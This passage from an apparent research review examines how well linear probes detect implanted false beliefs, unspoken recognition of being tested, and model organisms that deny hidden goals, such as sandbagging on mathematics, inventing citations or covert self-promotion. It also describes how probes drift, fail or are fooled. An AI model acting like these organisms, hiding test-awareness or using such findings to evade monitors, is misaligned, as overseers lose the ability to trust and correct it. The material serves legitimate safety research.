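Nutter and colleagues also measured belief without a probe, using fill-in-the-blank questions such as "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional? It is". They compared the probabilities of the two answers and averaged over seven wordings and three system prompts. The table shows both measures for Qwen3-14B, in percent.

| Entities | Probe: before | Direct | Grafted | Questions: before | Direct | Grafted |
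|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 76 | 60 | 67 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Fictional | 52 | 51 | 52 | 8 | 52 | 30 |
| Made-up | 45 | 50 | 48 | 6 | 59 | 23 |
| PRISM-4 and Nexus Research | 47 | 54 | 58 | 25 | 95 | 98 |

The gap between real and made-up entities shrank on both measures, but for different reasons. Measured with the probe, credibility fell for real entities and barely rose for made-up ones. In the answers to the questions, made-up entities became much more credible, while real ones stayed the same.

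Drift would produce this pattern in the probe's scores. If a fixed probe no longer fits the activations as well, or if its scores all shift, its averages move closer to 50%. Real entities started 26 points above that level and made-up ones only 5 below it, so the average for real entities had further to move. If the model had come to represent made-up entities the way it represents real ones, their score should have risen towards 76%.

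The questions could also be misleading. For four of the seven wordings on Qwen, the two answers together typically had less than 5% of the total probability, so comparing them ignored most of the model's likely responses. The researchers therefore sampled free responses and had another model judge whether each one treated the entity as real. Excluding unclear responses, the directly fine-tuned Qwen models treated made-up entities as real 58% of the time, compared with 1% before fine-tuning and 11% after grafting. Fine-tuning therefore did change the models' behaviour, but a general tendency to answer "real" would produce much the same results as a changed belief about each entity.

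Drift towards 50% cannot explain all of the probe's results, because it would not have raised the probability for PRISM-4 and Nexus Research from 47% to 54% or 58%. Comparing them with other entities in the same model also removes much of the effect of a compressed scale. On Qwen, they were 4% of the way from the average for made-up entities to the average for real ones before fine-tuning, 42% after direct fine-tuning and 52% after grafting. On Llama, the figures were 26%, 95% and 98%. The probe results therefore support the same conclusion as the questions, at least on Llama, that fine-tuning implanted the intended belief, even though the raw probabilities (57% and 66%) look unimpressive.

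### Measurements that would separate the two explanations

The simplest improvement is to measure the probability gap between true and false unrelated statements in every fine-tuned model, and divide the entity gap by it. If both gaps shrink by the same factor, the drop in the entity gap needs no separate explanation.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts and measured how much higher a truth probe scored the true version than the false one. They divided this margin by the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts, which corrects for a change in scale but not for a rotation of the truth direction.

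All the fine-tuned models repeated the false version in their answers, but they differed in how far the probe scored the true version above the false one. Models with larger margins in favour of the true version gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The researchers treated the fact about Pluto as an outlier. This pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if the margins were only a by-product of general damage, since the most damaged models would then have small margins and many misaligned answers. The probe therefore seems to have picked up a difference that the models' direct answers did not show.

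Nutter and colleagues also trained some models to associate the synthetic documents with a special tag at the start. This nearly eliminated probe drift on Qwen. The AUROC on unrelated statements in a chat was 0.978 before direct fine-tuning and 0.970 after. When tested with the questions, these models still gave made-up entities a 28% chance of being real, up from 6% originally. If the fixed probe also scored made-up entities higher in these models, drift would be an unlikely explanation for the increase.

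Researchers can also refit the probe on the fine-tuned model. Suppose activations have two entries, and before fine-tuning true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). The original probe uses only the first entry, so the gap between statements about real and made-up entities is 2. Fine-tuning could reduce it to 0.6 in two ways:

- **Drift:** all true statements move to (0.3, 1) and all false ones to (−0.3, −1).
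- **Changed belief:** statements about made-up entities move to (0.4, 0), and everything else stays in place.

After drift, a new probe trained on unrelated statements would point along (0.3, 1), and the gap along that direction would be about 2.1. After a change of belief, the new probe would be the same as the old one, and the gap would still be 0.6.

If the probe is refitted after fine-tuning, the before and after scores come from different probes. The new probe may use a feature that the old one ignored, such as how familiar a statement is, so a difference between the scores may reflect the change of probe rather than a change in the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an experiment with about 2,000 probes in which the system prompts used for fitting accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC. The new probe is also fitted to the researcher's labels, so if fine-tuning changed the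 model's beliefs about some training statements, the probe would learn to match the labels instead of those beliefs.

Testing both probes on both models would help check whether the new probe measures the same thing as the old one. If both give the same gap on the original model, the new probe is less likely to be measuring something else. A compromise is to continue training the old probe from its existing weights. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares this with fixed and fully retrained probes when the model is trained against the probe's scores.

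If the goal is to measure belief, training the new probe on the entities themselves would be a mistake, because even success on held-out entities would show only that the distinction can be decoded. The same is true of the probes that Slocum's team trained to find implants.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) used a measurement that needs no probe to study models further pre-trained on false claims. The researchers replaced the last token's activation at a given layer with the clean model's and checked whether the model again preferred the original answer. For made-up entities, a return to "fictional" would show that the altered activation at that layer was responsible for the new answer. If the model still answered "real", the cause might lie in later layers or at other token positions.

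The same study measured the overall similarity between the two models' activations with linear CKA, a standard index. Linear CKA could not show whether the base-model probe still worked after fine-tuning, because rotating all the activations together leaves the index unchanged but can make a fixed probe useless.

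## Hidden recognition of tests and hidden goals: when probes fail and when they work

Researchers who implant a false belief in a model know which statements are false, but they have no such label for whether a model has recognised that a prompt is a test, because this varies from prompt to prompt. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Developers usually measure recognition by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this can miss many cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned them unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

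Donnelly and colleagues trained a model organism to signal in its answer whether it classifies the prompt as a test. They used this signal as the label for linear probes, but the probes mostly failed to predict it.

### A marker that labels each prompt

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models insert the section sign (§) into an answer whenever they take the conversation to be an evaluation. The fine-tuned model learned to do this, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested. The researchers had another model edit out those passages, then trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the edited reasoning. The final model rarely mentions tests in its reasoning but still inserts the section sign.

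The table covers six of the 16 test sets: MMLU (exam questions), BBH (reasoning puzzles), HarmBench (harmful requests), WildChat (real conversations with users), and EvalAwareBench and Triggers (both mostly harmful requests with hints of a test). The first two columns give the share of prompts on which the original model's reasoning mentions a test-like question or a user who is testing it. The other columns give the organism's marker rate when the system prompt only identifies it as an X100 model, and when the prompt also says that the model is or is not under evaluation. All figures are percentages.

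| Test set | Original: test-like question | Original: user is testing | Marker | Marker, told "evaluation" | Marker, told "not evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| BBH | 44.5 | 1.5 | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench | 0.5 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| EvalAwareBench | 10.0 | 14.5 | 11.7 | 70.8 | 0.3 |
| Triggers | 8.0 | 27.0 | 4.8 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| WildChat | 7.5 | 9.5 | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 |

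### How far the marker stands for recognising a test

The last column shows that the marker is more than a reaction to question format. One sentence in the system prompt nearly eliminates it on MMLU, although the questions are still multiple-choice. However, the organism may just be applying the rule from the documents to that sentence, so this result does not show that it forms a judgement about prompts without such a statement.

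For those prompts, Donnelly and colleagues compared the marker with the original model's written reasoning. The organism inserted the marker 72.4% of the time if the original model had called the prompt test-like and 16.5% of the time otherwise, a correlation of 0.42. If the original model had remarked that the user might be testing it, the organism inserted the marker less often (10.6%) than otherwise (23.7%), a correlation of −0.09. The marker therefore reflects recognition of exam-like questions and largely misses suspicion about the user's intentions. A probe that correctly detected this suspicion would score poorly against the marker.

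Even the correlation of 0.42 may be weak evidence about the probes' task, which was to distinguish prompts within a single test set. The correlation pools all 16 test sets, so it could come mostly from differences between them, such as MMLU scoring high on both measures and HarmBench low on both.

The training may also have tied the marker to format. The researchers kept benchmark questions where the model had used the marker and real conversations where it had not, then reinforced both patterns. This could explain why the organism marks nearly every MMLU question although the original model calls only a third of them test-like. Alternatively, the original model may recognise the others as tests without saying so.

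### Ten base-fitted probes

Donnelly and colleagues fitted ten probes to the original model and applied them unchanged to the organism. Four were contrast-pair directions, each the difference between mean activations on prompts that describe an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use. The largest set of pairs, TH-16, has 16, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". They trained the other six probes on the original model's reasoning on eight separate benchmarks, to distinguish the token just before a sentence that mentions a test from the token before an ordinary sentence. These six were a difference-of-means probe and a logistic classifier for each of three labels: a test-like question, a user who is testing the model, or either.

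They applied the probes at 11 token positions, all before the marker appeared. At each position they chose the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out labels from the original model. These choices were unstable. For TH-16, the chosen layer ranged from 9 to 63 in a 64-layer network, so the labels were of little use for deciding where to probe.

The probes did best just before the model began to reason. The difference-of-means probe for either kind of remark scored highest there, with a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. The four contrast-pair directions had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

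| Benchmark | Best probe | TH-16 |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The high scores on BBH are misleading because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973, better than either probe in the table. The best probe reached 0.979 on BBH at the first token of the user's message, before the model had processed the rest of it. That probe's median over the other three benchmarks is 0.527, and its only convincing success is on WildChat.

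The researchers also scored 12 neutral directions, choosing their layers in the same way. They took the 95th percentile of these directions' AUROCs on each benchmark, and the median across benchmarks was 0.692. The best probe therefore did not clearly beat directions unrelated to tests. This comparison is strict because a different neutral direction can do well on each benchmark, whereas the probe uses the same direction on all of them.

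Two other methods, also built on the original model, were not much better, so the weak results are not specific to linear probes. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words by approximating the effect of the later layers, had a median AUROC of 0.717 with the best of 22 readouts. An activation oracle reached 0.632.

Probe drift could have contributed, because all these methods were built on the original model. Donnelly and colleagues did not fit a probe to the organism's own activations, so their results can't show whether the information was missing or had moved. Training a probe on the organism's markers from some benchmarks and testing it on other benchmarks would help distinguish these two possibilities.

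### Labels that change when the model answers again

Part of the marker's variation may also be random. The researchers used one answer per prompt as the label because the overall marker rate hardly changed when they sampled eight answers to each prompt. But that rate could stay stable even if different prompts got the marker each time.

Over 200 BBH prompts, the marker rate had a reported standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points between samples. If every prompt had the same 63% chance of producing the marker, the standard deviation would be √(0.63 × 0.37 / 200), or 3.4 points. By this rough check, the prompt must largely determine the label on BBH.

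On EvalAwareBench, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, and chance alone at a rate of 12% would give 2.3. An estimate from eight samples is imprecise, but it suggests that many of these labels would change if the organism answered again. A probe that reads the prompt cannot predict this random variation, so an AUROC near 0.5 on EvalAwareBench is weaker evidence against the probes than it seems. A better test would sample several answers per prompt and have the probe predict how often the marker appears.

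### Steering without detection

TH-16 was almost useless for predicting the marker outside BBH, but adding it to the activations strongly changed how often the marker appeared. The table gives the marker rate in percent. HarmBench was not among the detection benchmarks, and only about 20 of its 400 prompts produced the marker without steering.

| Test set | TH-16 AUROC | No steering | Towards evaluation | Towards deployment |
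|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | – | 5.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 4.8 | 45.7 | 0.0 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 0.2 |
| WildChat | 0.477 | 14.8 | 37.5 | 0.9 |
| BBH | 0.931 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 37.9 |

These results are compatible because a direction is useful for detection if ordinary prompts differ along it in a way that matches the label, but useful for steering if later layers respond to a change along it, even one that ordinary prompts never produce.

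Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the prompt states that it is an evaluation and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the question looks like an exam question and 0 otherwise. The model inserts the marker if the sum is at least 1. Ordinary benchmark prompts never state that they are evaluations, so the first entry is always 0 and a probe on it has an AUROC of 0.5. But adding 1 to that entry makes the marker appear on every prompt, and subtracting 1 removes it even from exam questions.

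TH-16 may work this way, since it was built from prompts that state the context outright. Stating the context in the system prompt had an even larger effect, raising the marker rate on HarmBench to 94.3%.

The researchers also set up the two tests differently. For detection, they read TH-16 at a single layer, which they chose using the original model's labels (layer 14 at this position). For steering, they changed six layers at once. To push towards evaluation, they added a vector 10% as long as a typical activation at every fourth layer from 8 to 28. To push towards deployment, they used 12% at every fourth layer from 20 to 40. Because the residual stream carries additions forward, six pushes of 10% could add up to more than half the length of an activation. The researchers also chose the steering layers and strengths by how much they changed the organism's marker rate, while limiting the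 loss of accuracy on another benchmark, but they did not tune detection on the marker.

A successful steering experiment therefore shows that the model's behaviour can depend on the direction, but it doesn't validate the probe as a detector. Even the conclusion about behaviour needs a control, and Donnelly and colleagues compared TH-16 with other evaluation-related directions but not with random ones. The two pushes had opposite effects, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't show that the direction specifically represents evaluation. Steering with defection probes raised a similar problem, since it could induce a backdoor's behaviour without blocking its trigger.

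A direction that detects well doesn't necessarily steer well either. In the first round of tuning, the best detector was the weakest of five directions at steering towards evaluation. It raised the marker rate on separate WildChat prompts from 4.4% to 12.9%, whereas TH-16 raised it to 23.6%.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found a clearer case of detection without steering. They computed difference-of-means probes at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using six sets of contrasting texts. The best probe, at layer 24, distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.829. The layer-23 probe they used for most later experiments reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

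These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layers using the same dataset on which they reported the scores. The labels also record where a prompt came from, not whether the model recognised it as a test. This makes the task easier than predicting the marker, since tests and real conversations differ in many ways that a model can represent without inferring whether it is being tested.

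Nguyen and colleagues then told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The steering may have been too weak, since it changed one layer and used normalised vectors multiplied by at most 1. The researchers also steered with sparse features. The best of these recovered 25%, but one for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%, so an effect of that size doesn't require a feature related to testing.

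### Eight models that deny their hidden goals

Probes did much better on models that deny having a hidden goal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested eight model organisms, all LoRA adapters on Qwen3.6-27B. Seven came from the UK AI Security Institute, including one that invents citations on AI-safety questions and another that answers mathematics questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish. The researchers trained the eighth themselves to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers.

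The probes were organism-fitted, but they did not learn from the hidden goals. Their training data, called FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations, about half of which include a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. The researchers ran these texts through each organism and trained four kinds of probe on the activations:

- a linear probe at each of six layers, with the results averaged
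- a small neural network (MLP) at each of the same layers, also averaged
- a covariance probe, which measures how activations from the six layers vary together across tokens
- an axial probe, a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers

For the test, they asked each organism whether it had a particular goal. A denial was a lie if the organism had that goal and honest if the goal belonged to another organism. They kept only lies whose written reasoning revealed the goal, then removed the reasoning before running the probe. After the denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the probe's score for the reply "No" from its score for "Yes". The table gives AUROCs. Those in the last column are calculated from the probabilities the organism assigns to "No" and "Yes" after the same question, without a probe.

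| Organism | Linear | MLP | Axial | Covariance | Organism's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Flattering feedback | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Invented citations | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Mathematics | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Assumes user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
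| Assumes user is a man | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The non-linear probes' extra capacity helped with falsehoods like those in the training data but gave no clear advantage on hidden goals. On held-out FIBS conversations, the axial probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 and the linear probes averaged 0.925 on a larger Qwen model. The extra capacity did help with hidden goals when the researchers left out the follow-up question and kept the reasoning. On the seven institute organisms, the axial probe then had a median of 0.94, while single-layer linear probes from the four deeper layers had medians of 0.74 to 0.86.

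Regularisation also mattered less than it does with 100 prompts. A linear probe on this model has 5,121 weights, and there were roughly 153,000 training conversations, or about 30 per weight. The researchers tried two strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training much as an L2 penalty does, and zero worked best for every kind of probe.

The organism's own answer was about as informative as any probe, whereas asking the sleeper agents did no better than chance. A median AUROC of 0.90 still allows many errors. With the threshold set to flag at most 2% of honest denials, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. It caught 94% for Bird Labs but only 17% for self-promotion.

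The lies and the honest denials in this test answer different questions, so a probe could be responding partly to the topic. The Bird Labs organism is a good control because it has the goal only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, so its denials to free-tier users are true. The axial probe's AUROC fell from 0.997 for enterprise customers to 0.745 for free-tier users, and the share of denials it flagged fell from 94% to 2%. Both conditions use the same weights, so a checkpoint signature cannot explain this difference. An AUROC of 0.745 is still above chance, probably because the topic or some trace of the goal raises the score.

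### Why the mathematics model is different

The four probes achieved AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.64 on the mathematics organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it denies having it. They note that its reasoning describes underperforming with phrases like "I am trained to", whereas other organisms write directly about what they do or know. An activation oracle also did worst on this organism, though its AUROC of 0.80 was higher than the probes'.

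Hollinsworth and colleagues then put an example of the hidden behaviour before the question. They had the organism answer a mathematics problem first, and kept only the conversations in which it deliberately underperformed. The axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They conclude that the probe can detect this organism's false denials once the behaviour is in the context.

But the conversation now contains a wrong answer that the probe could detect instead. The honest denials in this test followed tasks related to other goals, so no deliberately wrong mathematics came before them. A better comparison would put the same wrong answer before an honest denial of some other goal. If the probe gave that denial a high score, it would be responding to the wrong mathematics.

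### Why the two studies are not directly comparable

It would be wrong to conclude from the medians of 0.66 and 0.90 that hidden goals are easier to detect than recognition of a test, or that organism-fitting made the difference. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Donnelly and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Whether a marker appears later | Whether a denial is a lie |
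| Selection of cases | One answer per prompt, clear or not | Only clear lies and honest denials |
| What the probe reads | The prompt, before any reasoning | A finished denial and a follow-up question |
| Model used for fitting | The original model | The organism |
| Fitting data | 1 to 16 prompt pairs, or up to 1,606 sentences | About 153,000 conversations |
| Layers | One, chosen for each position | Six, combined |

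The follow-up question alone could make a large difference, because it prompts the model to assess its own statement just before the probe reads the activations. Donnelly and colleagues avoided such questions because they change the input, and a model asked about a test may recognise one it had not noticed.

Researchers could isolate the effect of fitting the probes on the organism by training the FIBS probes on the original Qwen3.6-27B instead and applying them to the same denials. If the scores stayed near 0.90, the training data or the follow-up question would better explain the success.

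### Censored models from ordinary developers

Model organisms may differ from models that became deceptive through ordinary training. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied released Chinese models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge they usually withhold.

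The researchers trained one logistic-regression probe on Qwen3-32B and another on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, using 306 contrast pairs. In each pair, the same true statement follows an instruction to be accurate in one version and inaccurate in the other. They normalised the activations and set the penalty to λ = 10. If this λ is 1/C in scikit-learn's terms, it corresponds to at most 10/612, or about 0.016, in the notation used here, which is not an especially strong penalty.

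They tried every layer with ten wordings of the instruction and chose layer 47 for the larger model and layer 20 for the smaller one, based on how the probes performed on role-playing scenarios, TruthfulQA, and answers to ten censored questions. The probe's weights came entirely from unrelated data, but the choice of layer and wording depended partly on those ten questions. The final test used 90 separate questions.

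The probes transferred to the censored answers. On the smaller model, they were almost as accurate as self-classification, in which the model judged its own answer presented as another model's. On the larger model, self-classification was more accurate than the probe and nearly as accurate as an uncensored model. The wording of the request mattered. When asked directly whether its last response had been inaccurate, the smaller model reported an inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

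Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same 90 questions with newer models and probes trained on FIBS. With a follow-up question, all four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, Qwen3.5-2B, where the AUROCs were between 0.61 and 0.80. This may not be an improvement over the earlier probes, because Casademunt and colleagues measured accuracy at a threshold set on ordinary instructions. A shift in scores can lower that accuracy without changing the AUROC.

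Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only answers that another model had rated as almost entirely truthful or almost certainly deceptive. This excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The truthful answers that remained came from 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model. The probes may therefore have partly distinguished between questions, not just between truthful and deceptive answers. A fairer test would compare truthful and deceptive answers to the same question.
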